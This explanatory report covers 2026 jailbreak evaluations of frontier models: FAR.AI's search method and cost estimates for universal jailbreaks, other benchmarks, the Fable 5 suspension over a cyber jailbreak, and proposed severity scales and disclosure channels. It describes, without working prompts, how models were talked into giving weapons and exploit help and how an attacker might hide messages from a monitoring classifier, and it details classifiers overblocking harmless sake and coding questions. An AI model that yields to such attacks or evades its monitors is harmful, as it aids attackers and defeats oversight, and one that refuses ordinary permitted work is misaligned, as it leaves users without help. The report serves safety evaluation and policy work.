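Each attack had to work on a range of requests. FAR.AI wrote 360, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical requests that did not mention a harmful purpose but had little legitimate use, and two outside specialists rated each of these. The other half were less technical and openly malicious.

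Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 prompts per model, so FAR.AI narrowed the field in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. It tried each attack on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. It tried the survivors on 24 new requests and again kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain. An attack that succeeded on at least 54 of them, or three quarters, counted as a universal jailbreak.

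Automated graders judged whether each answer was helpful, addressed the request, and contained enough of the harmful details on a checklist. An answer had to pass all three checks.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
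| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above $14,200 |

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) adds the random and expert-guided counts, which gives totals of 448 for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Of the 500 expert-guided attacks, 77 per cent were universal in at least one domain against Grok and 46 per cent against Gemini, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to either model. The expert-guided attacks succeeded most in the domains where random attacks also did best, so experience mainly helped to exploit weaknesses that an undirected program could already find.

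The four models looked almost equally safe when tested without jailbreaks. FAR.AI gave each model 360 plain requests, ten times each, and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. Grok 4.5 complied with 15 requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol with one each, and Claude Fable 5 with none. A test that used only plain requests would have missed nearly all of the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol.

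### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 by dividing the money it spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. It therefore spent about $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a figure of $24 for Grok's cyber safeguards alone, which counts only the spending on cyber requests and the jailbreaks that worked on them. The announcement describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, but FAR.AI's full results contain no universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 in biology.

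A simple average has two drawbacks as a measure of what an attacker would spend. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and would stop after finding it. Many of the jailbreaks may also be slight variations on one idea, so the model may have fewer separate weaknesses than jailbreaks.

FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate. It imagines an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops those that succeed on fewer than half. The attacker tests the survivors on 103 requests in total, enough to be reasonably sure that a jailbreak is universal, and stops at the first that passes. The expected cost is

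*Cost* = *c* × [8 + *s* × (103 − 8)] × (*N* / *W*) × *r*

where *c* is the average price of one attempt and *s* is the share of candidates that survive the first check. *N* is the number of candidates and *W* is how many of them should pass both checks, so *N*/*W* is the number an attacker has to go through to find one. The last term, *r*, raises the cost when the successful candidates closely resemble one another.

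Suppose an attempt costs five cents, one candidate in ten passes the first check, and one in 50 passes both. Each candidate then takes an average of 17.5 attempts, or about 88 cents, so the attacker pays about $44 to find a universal jailbreak. If the successes are so alike that *r* is two, the cost doubles to about $88.

FAR.AI's estimates with the real data were:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
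|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skipped the quick first check would pay much more, $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini, again excluding biology. FAR.AI also varied its other assumptions, which changed the dollar amounts but not the order of the models.

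The $14,200 is a lower bound. If a universal jailbreak of this kind exists, an attacker would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. When a search finds nothing, *W* is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost, so FAR.AI instead sets *W* to three, using the rule of three described earlier. Every failed search gets the same lower bound, including the one in biology for Grok, so the figure cannot be used to judge whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether either protects biology better than Grok does.

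FAR.AI claims a gap of more than a hundredfold by comparing this floor with the simple averages. On the second estimate, the floor is about 70 to 140 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The real gap could be much larger, because nobody knows how far the true cost is above the floor. All of these figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which costs money to build, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating a market price.

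### How GPT-5.6 Sol could pass and still be broken

Five days after the leaderboard appeared, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They did not describe the method or say who found it. But Gleave is FAR.AI's chief executive, so he evidently does not regard his organization's result of zero as proof that the model is secure. AISI's testers had also jailbroken GPT-5.6 repeatedly before its release.

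The most important difference is that human testers adapt after each failure, and AISI's could also see how the classifiers had labelled their attempts. FAR.AI excluded methods that adapt to the target because they cost too much to run across so many requests. It acknowledges that these methods can be especially effective against the best-protected models, where static attacks tend to stop working.

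Timing probably contributed as well. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that AISI found before launch.

Many static attacks could still work despite the 1,500 failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 failures among randomly drawn combinations mean that probably no more than about 0.3 per cent of such combinations work. But with 100 million combinations, that still allows for up to about 300,000 that do. An attacker drawing at random would have to try hundreds of combinations, and perhaps vastly more, to find one of them, while someone who understood why they worked could go straight to one.

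The cost floor has the same limitation. If a specialist who charges $200 an hour found a universal jailbreak in ten hours, the search would cost $2,000, about a seventh of the floor. The floor would still be correct for the kind of search FAR.AI ran.

A jailbreak can also be serious without being universal. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the US government's shutdown of Claude Fable 5 to an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak. FAR.AI's results would not include an attack that worked on only a few kinds of request.

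Public reports probably understate how often people jailbreak the strongest models. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and both bar participants from publishing their findings without permission.

### Google DeepMind's objection

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety and security", because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI did count jailbreaks without ranking the harm they could do. It checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct or usable for harm. It also deliberately left out the most extreme requests, partly because safeguards may recognize those more easily. Its outside specialists disagreed about some of the chemistry and explosives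 requests, which can overlap with legitimate industrial work.

Still, the 249 universal jailbreaks can't be dismissed on grounds of severity. To count as universal, an attack had to succeed on at least 54 of the 72 requests in a domain. Only 36 of the 72 were less technical, so every universal jailbreak obtained answers to at least 18 technical requests. The jailbreaks probably can't be dismissed as producing wrong answers either, since AISI's jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy and OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol left the model's score on hacking tasks almost unchanged.

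Because of this objection, though, the totals can't be treated as a measure of danger. A model with 400 versions of one jailbreak for crude explosives might be less dangerous than a model with a single jailbreak for engineering a pathogen. To compare the danger in such cases, testers would need to grade the answers for accuracy and usefulness, which FAR.AI plans to do more of in later editions.

### Why biology is better protected

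FAR.AI and AISI agree that developers' safeguards are strongest in biology. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four main models, including the two that failed in every other domain. All four blocked at least 80 per cent of FAR.AI's plain biology requests before the model could answer. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks at that stage and relied instead on refusal training, which worked well against plain requests but badly against jailbreaks.

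However, the biology result is less certain than the others. FAR.AI's staff checked 600 graded answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks overall and 33 per cent of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of successes at random, even an attack that worked every time would score only about 67 per cent in biology, below the cut-off for a universal jailbreak. The errors cannot be spread that evenly, because the expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology against the older Grok 4.3. But the graders may have missed some universal jailbreaks that worked on Grok 4.5 or Gemini.

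The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are less open to doubt. FAR.AI's staff also read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, earlier models from the same companies, and found no successful jailbreak that the graders had missed. The graders wrongly counted only 2.3 per cent of failed attacks as successful, so such mistakes do not explain the high counts for Grok and Gemini.

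Google and xAI evidently know how to protect a domain, but they had not done so in others. Gleave's explanation in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* is partly historical. Developers began with biology and focused their voluntary commitments on it, and a new safeguard needs about a year of refinement before it is ready for everyday use.

Gleave also thinks biology is easier to protect. A developer can block a wide range of biology questions with little loss of business, since most customers never ask one. Such broad blocking also catches harmless questions. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated it as a biology question and passed it to a weaker model. The same approach would fail in cybersecurity, because writing a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder's control of a computer, is much like writing an ordinary driver, and coding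 tools bring in much of the companies' revenue. AISI similarly suggests that a subject with few harmless uses is easier to defend.

This explanation is encouraging for chemical and nuclear weapons, where Google and xAI could probably copy what they did in biology, but discouraging for cyberattacks.

### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Under FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with the results, developers should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", so that no known or easily discovered version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably elicit practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to meet the standard. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not fail, but FAR.AI avoids calling this a guarantee of security.

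The argument for the standard is that other companies already meet it. FAR.AI recommends monitoring a model's reasoning and internal activity, filtering prompts and answers independently, training models to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks instead of single ones. Some developers already use publicly described defences of this kind in their products, so a company that fails cannot easily say that the technology does not exist.

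The Minimal Standard is more useful as a rule than xAI's limit of one in 20 because it describes the attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. But the attacker it describes is weak and never adapts, and the cut-off used in the tests is lenient. An attack that obtained 50 of the 72 answers in a domain would not count as universal, though few regulators would accept a model that gave that many.

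A developer could also train its model on the listed techniques, and the model could then pass without being much safer against new ones. FAR.AI tries to limit this by adapting the techniques instead of copying public prompts word for word, and it intends to update the list.

The biggest omission is over-refusal. FAR.AI asked no harmless questions, so a model that refused everything would have matched the best result. GPT-5.6 Sol did not get its zero by refusing everything, at least in biology, where SecureBio found that it allowed 99 per cent of harmless requests. For Fable 5, the only evidence is that its classifiers are strict. They blocked all 360 of FAR.AI's plain harmful requests before the model answered, and they also blocked the question about sake.

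### AILuminate and the resilience gap

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops benchmarks, has a broader test called the AILuminate Jailbreak benchmark, which covers 39 models and measures how much worse each behaves under attack. Testers first ask hazardous questions without a jailbreak and record the share of acceptable answers. They then apply widely known public jailbreaks and grade the new answers in the same way. MLCommons calls the difference between the two shares the resilience gap, and reports it overall and for each type of hazard.

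A model's resilience gap is the fall in its share of acceptable answers under jailbreaks. If 95 per cent of its answers are acceptable without jailbreaks and 75 per cent with them, the gap is 20 percentage points. A large gap means that a good score on plain questions does not hold when people try to get round the safeguards. FAR.AI's results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are an extreme example of this problem.

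Ranking models by the gap alone, though, can put the worse one first. A model that falls from 60 to 55 per cent has a gap of only five points, but it gives far more unacceptable answers under attack than the model that falls from 95 to 75. A buyer should look at the score under attack and use the gap to see how much of the shortfall the attack caused.

Public jailbreaks are also flawed as test material because developers patch the exact prompts that circulate most widely. FAR.AI adapted its techniques for this reason. A small resilience gap may therefore show that a company patches the jailbreaks posted on online forums, which is useful to know but gives little evidence of how the model would handle a new attack.

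Cisco criticizes AILuminate and similar benchmarks for testing only single prompts, which its own tests found to be a poor guide to longer conversations.

### Fortress and the price of caution

Scale AI designed its Fortress benchmark to also catch over-refusal, which FAR.AI did not measure. The benchmark pairs 1,010 adversarial prompts with harmless versions. Experts wrote the adversarial prompts, basing them on American and international law. A panel of AI judges grades the answers against criteria written for each prompt, which should be more reliable than searching them for words such as "sorry".

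Every model gets an average risk score, for how readily it produces potentially harmful content, and an over-refusal score, for how often it rejects the harmless prompts. A good model has low scores on both.

Scale AI ranks the models by risk score alone and prints the over-refusal score beside it in brackets. A model that refused every question would therefore come first, so readers have to look at both scores.

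Fortress also covers more risks than the company frameworks do. It includes political violence and financial crime as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. A model's average score could therefore improve because it had become better at refusing to help with fraud, even if it was no better at refusing to help with biological weapons. Scale AI has published 500 of the prompts, which lets other researchers repeat part of the test but also lets developers train on them. It keeps the rest private so that developers can't train on the whole set.

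### Where the rankings agree and where they conflict

Cisco and FAR.AI ranked the four main developers in much the same order, even though they used different attacks, covered different kinds of harm and tested different versions of the models. In Cisco's conversations, attacks succeeded least often against Anthropic's model, then OpenAI's, and far more often against Google's and xAI's. FAR.AI also found xAI's model weakest and Google's next. Their agreement is better evidence of a real difference between the companies than either study alone.

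Outside testers differ over how well the leading models resist jailbreaks. Cisco's attacks succeeded in 16 per cent of conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and 25 per cent with GPT-5.4, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in later models from the same companies. Much of the difference comes from what each tester measures. An attack that works on one request in five adds to Cisco's success rate but falls well short of FAR.AI's cut-off for a universal jailbreak. Cisco also used an adaptive attacker and included milder content, such as profanity, in its tests.

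The evidence conflicts on whether smarter models are safer. In a study with Gray Swan, AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Differences in test scores accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. Cisco, however, cites research in which scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability.

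Both can be right if the benchmarks are too easy. A more capable model may recognize crude disguises, and so do better on a fixed list of attacks, without being any harder for an inventive person to break. Greater capability can even help an attacker, who can communicate with the model undetected in a language or code that the model can interpret but the classifier monitoring it cannot. Newer versions are also not always more robust. Grok 4.5's biology protections improved on those of Grok 4.3, but FAR.AI found at least as many universal jailbreaks as before in each of the other four domains. AISI's researchers conclude that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a developer puts into them.

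Gray Swan launched the newest comparison, its Frontier Hazard Tracker, in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. This supports Cisco's and Anthropic's case for testing whole conversations. It also qualifies FAR.AI's reassuring results in biology, which came from attacks of one or two messages. Without a rate for each model, the finding does not show whether the safeguards weakened slightly or failed almost completely.

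Google's position in the tracker is almost the reverse of its position on the leaderboard. Its Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon resisted prompt injection best, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts in 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Both Google models are newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google may have improved its safeguards generally, but prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. Gray Swan's figures should matter to a hospital choosing a model to read incoming email, but neither the hospital nor a regulator could use them to judge whether someone could talk the same model into helping with a nerve agent.

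## What happens when a jailbreak is found after release?

AISI has jailbroken every system it has tested, so a developer has to expect somebody to jailbreak its model after release. Company frameworks contain little about what should happen then. In June 2026 the US government responded to one reported jailbreak by ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5, three days after the model's release. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed scale for judging it. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum have since drafted two similar scales, but only for cyberattacks.

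More cases like this are likely. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article for security professionals, describes a proof that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, published the same month. Vassilev argues that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. That means a jailbreak always exists, but developers can still make it hard to find.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

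Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the less restricted version, to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. On Friday 12 June, it received an export-control directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

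The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier AI in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive was also an awkward way to deal with a jailbreak because, as Anthropic describes it, it restricted who could use the models. If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from others, an American could have kept using the same jailbreak.

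The government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud service. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. On 26 June the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the public got the model back on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who had access.

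### How serious was the jailbreak?

On the day of the order, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to fix the flaws in a particular codebase. The demonstration Anthropic had seen revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

Anthropic also pointed out that before release, the US government, AISI, private organizations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* later reported that FAR.AI's simpler attacks had not found one either. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models over narrow jailbreaks, developers would have to stop releasing new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe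 releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The government's reasons are harder to assess because, Anthropic says, the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Resilient Cyber says the worry was that offensive cyber capabilities would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 without its safeguards is Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Officials who learned of a weakness in those safeguards three days after launch could have made a reasonable case for acting before they knew how serious it was.

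Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done. It found that GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, all less capable than Fable 5, could spot these flaws too. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. This is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave an attacker very little extra help.

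It is weaker evidence about the technique, because a jailbreak that exposes easy flaws in one program might expose harder ones in another. Anthropic says the technique revealed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but does not describe trying it on harder targets. Anthropic's 12 June statement also did not mention the exploit code, which made the jailbreak sound less serious than the company's later account does.

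Researchers at CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the incident, and Anthropic reports that they agreed both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the original safeguards were hardly grounds for an emergency shutdown. But CAISI has stopped publishing its assessments, so the public has only Anthropic's word for this. The published evidence, nearly all of which comes from Anthropic, favors the company's argument.

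### Four categories of cyber request

After the model's return, Anthropic explained which cyber requests Fable 5's classifiers should block. Many security tasks are dual-use, meaning that they help both attackers and defenders, so Anthropic sorts requests by how much each side gains:

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data | Block all |
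| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow; a block is probably a mistake |

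High-risk dual use is the most difficult category. In penetration testing, for example, a company pays specialists to break into its systems and show it the weak points. The specialists take the same steps as a criminal, and only the company's authorization makes their work legitimate. A classifier reading the conversation can't check whether the company signed a contract.

Searching for vulnerabilities falls into two categories, depending on whether other models could find the same ones. Anthropic wants defenders to find and repair ordinary flaws, but it does not want attackers to get the very complex ones that usually only top experts can find. However, a classifier can't determine from a request to check code how hard the flaws will be to find. The boundary between the categories also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

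Amazon's jailbreak shows how hard the categories are to apply. Anthropic considers the behaviour a borderline case of routine defensive work that its safeguards block only as a precaution. That description fits the vulnerability findings, since other models could find the same vulnerabilities. But exploit development is on the high-risk list, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits, so the one exploit demonstration seems to be a high-risk kind of output, even if this example was too easy to matter.

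### What the safety margin costs harmless users

Fable 5 deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may only unlock answers to these requests, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets past the margin but unlocks only one specific dangerous behaviour.

Fable 5 launched with a much larger margin than any earlier Claude model. After Amazon's report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Retries would improve an attacker's chances, but Anthropic says the rare answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. The 99 per cent figure applies only to the technique the classifier was trained to block, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards would handle a new one.

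The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, which Anthropic lists as benign. A programmer with a simple bug may not much mind if Opus 4.8 answers instead, but someone trying to fix a flaw in a hospital's software before criminals find it loses the best available help. Research can also trigger the classifiers. The Resilient Cyber article reports that when its author asked Fable 5 for recent literature on jailbreaks, Opus 4.8 answered instead.

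Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless requests the new classifier blocks, so nobody outside the company can judge whether blocking this one technique justified the extra refusals. By Anthropic's account, the technique posed almost no danger, so even a small rise in over-refusal may have left users worse off. Anthropic itself probably benefited, because it could offer its model again.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes later updates that made the classifier block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. Anthropic can therefore undo some of the overblocking caused by a cautious launch. It will have less reason to do so in cybersecurity if it thinks one minor jailbreak could lead to another shutdown.

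### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CJS scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), each meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

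A jailbreak gets a score on each of four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The highest score, 4, is for expert-level output, or a significant boost to experts, with severe consequences if somebody misuses it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
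- Ease of weaponization is how little work and skill it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets full marks, while one that takes specialists months to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different kinds of expertise. Suppose a jailbreak takes great skill with language models to operate but produces attacks that would impress a professional hacker. The jailbreak would score high on capability gain and low on ease. If it produced many false leads that only a professional could sort out, the capability score would drop, because the attacker would have to supply the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

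The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already produced one especially dangerous result, if the developer cannot fix it soon, or if an attacker could combine it with other known jailbreaks. This cautious rule makes it harder for a developer to argue for a lower score, but a developer that does its own scoring could still give capability gain a low score at the start.

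Anthropic has also used a narrower definition of a jailbreak than the one in its CJS scale. In June a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, and a company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the demonstration did not count. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The researcher had only got the model to continue after it refused, without disabling the separate classifiers. Under the CJS scale, a cyber jailbreak that gives no meaningful help is still a jailbreak, but it gets the lowest rating. The scale's approach is better because it lets people discuss a finding's importance without first arguing about what to call it.

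### The same answer in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw, which no other tool or model could find. The capability gain would have been large, because only the attacker would have known about this way into a great many systems.

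If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, its breadth score would have been zero. The other scores would still have counted, and an assessor could have raised the final level, because Anthropic lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so.

If somebody used a jailbreak to get the same answer from a model today, the capability gain would be zero, because Log4Shell is well known and every scanner detects it. Scoring would stop at CJS-0, even though the model's behaviour is the same in both cases.

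This seems right for a single piece of information, but it means a rating needs a date. A jailbreak's capability score will tend to fall as other tools catch up, while its discoverability score jumps if someone posts the technique online. Developers would have to rescore old jailbreaks as well as rate new ones.

Because Anthropic's moving baseline includes other public models, a rival that releases a powerful model with weak safeguards lowers the severity of everyone else's jailbreaks. That is accurate for one attacker on one day, since he could use the rival's model instead. But each developer could point to the others' models and conclude that its own jailbreaks add nothing to what attackers can already do. California's SB 53 avoids this problem because its exclusion does not cover information available only from a rival's model.

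### Scoring the Fable 5 jailbreak

According to Anthropic, other models could produce the same answers, which would make the capability gain zero and the jailbreak CJS-0.

The government has not published a score. The right-hand column below shows how the axes would apply if the technique had given attackers something that other tools could not. A shutdown would be easiest to defend under that assumption.

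| Axis | Anthropic's account | If the jailbreak added real capability |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | Above 0, and up to 4 if it unlocked expert-level hacking |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, since it found several vulnerabilities; higher if it worked on other software and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Probably high, since the request was simple |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Low if Amazon and the government kept it secret; high if others could easily think of it |
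| Outcome | CJS-0 | A level that depends heavily on the capability gain |

The disagreement matters more because the technique is so simple. If asking Fable 5 to repair some code was enough to make it find dangerous flaws, almost anyone could have exploited that, but the simplicity hardly matters if the model would find only flaws that Haiku 4.5 could also find.

The scale therefore reduces most of the dispute to a question that testers could answer. They could test the jailbroken Fable 5 and other public models on software the models had not seen, with flaws of varying difficulty, and compare what each found. If Fable 5 found nothing the other models missed, the government's concern would have been misplaced. If it found flaws that only Mythos 5 could otherwise find, Anthropic would have been wrong to call the jailbreak minor. This test might have taken days, which is a long time in an emergency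 but much less than 19 days.

But even an agreed score would not have settled whether to suspend the model. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, and it is setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. Its draft does not specify the level at which a developer should withdraw a model, or when a government should force it to. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed ten days before the shutdown, does not address either question because it deals with voluntary reviews before release.

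### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

The Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework, released in November, is very similar. Tom's Hardware notes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum, but it could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the framework. The framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of the four axes. Capability gain and scope measure the jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure its likelihood.

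| | Anthropic's draft | The Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level output, or a significant boost to experts | Attacks similar to those possible with the unprotected model |
| Breadth or scope | 0 if the technique works on one vulnerability | 0 for one action or target; 3 for at least two unrelated types of attack without redesign |
| Effect of capability gain on the total | Zero ends the scoring | Acts as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores |
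| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4; assessors can raise it | Low to critical |

The Forum's top score for capability gain is easier to test. OpenAI made the necessary comparison for GPT-5.6 Sol in its CyberGym test. An assessor would still have to check what other tools can do, because fully jailbreaking a weak model may give an attacker nothing new.

Making capability gain a ceiling should also correct a weakness of simple addition. Suppose a widely shared trick scores 1 for capability gain and 3 on each of the other three axes, totaling 10. A secret jailbreak that unlocks everything but is very hard to find and use scores 3 for capability gain, 3 for scope, and 0 on each likelihood measure, totaling 6. The widely shared trick may deserve attention first, but calling it more severe would be misleading. Under Anthropic's draft, an assessor could raise the secret jailbreak's level but not lower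 the trick's.

The Forum also stresses that developers should still apply their usual policies to a jailbreak that scores zero. This matters for a company like Anthropic, which sometimes blocks behaviour that it considers harmless.

#### Biology and other omissions

Both scales cover only cyberattacks. Their biggest omission is biology, where developers rely most heavily on jailbreak resistance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but want developers to cooperate on similar work for other catastrophic risks.

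Adapting the scales to biology would take more than changing the examples. In cybersecurity, an assessor can run several models on the same software and compare the flaws they find. Measuring how much a jailbroken model helps a novice in a laboratory may require a trial with volunteers, which could take weeks or months. Ease of weaponization would also have to include the laboratory work that remains after the model has answered. Defenders can sometimes patch a newly discovered software flaw, but there is no equally quick way to protect people against a new pathogen.

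The scales also leave out where people use the model. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is much more dangerous against a model that can operate a company's computer systems than against a customer service chatbot. CVSS has had this problem for years, since its basic scores do not show whether attackers are exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to the internet. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-driven deadlines for federal agencies with a method that considers such factors. As an example of the most severe kind of jailbreak, Anthropic describes one that criminals are already using against power grids or banks, but none of its four axes measures active use.

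Resilient Cyber also questions whether AI companies should control a scale for rating their own failures, and suggests handing it to an independent security organization such as OWASP. The author has an interest in that solution because he is a founding member of OWASP's AI vulnerability scoring project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real. Anthropic would have had an incentive to rate the Fable 5 jailbreak zero, whatever the evidence showed.

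### How people report jailbreaks

Anthropic's dispute with the government began badly partly because the company did not know what it was accused of. On 12 June it had to work out which report had prompted the order. Communication can also be difficult for people who find a jailbreak in another company's model, because they often have nobody suitable to tell.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. To join either company's bug bounty for weapons jailbreaks, a researcher must apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement, and let the company grade the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness.

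Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, run through the bug-reporting platform HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But the programme doesn't pay for findings and covers only one type of harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic created it because the shutdown put the company under pressure, since weapons jailbreaks are no less risky than cyber ones.

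Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google argues that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs people to the feedback tools in its products. These tools let users mark an answer as unsafe or file a legal complaint, but don't let them explain how a universal jailbreak works or guarantee a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute Google's argument, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

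In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak. His report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

#### Why researchers consider the channels unsafe

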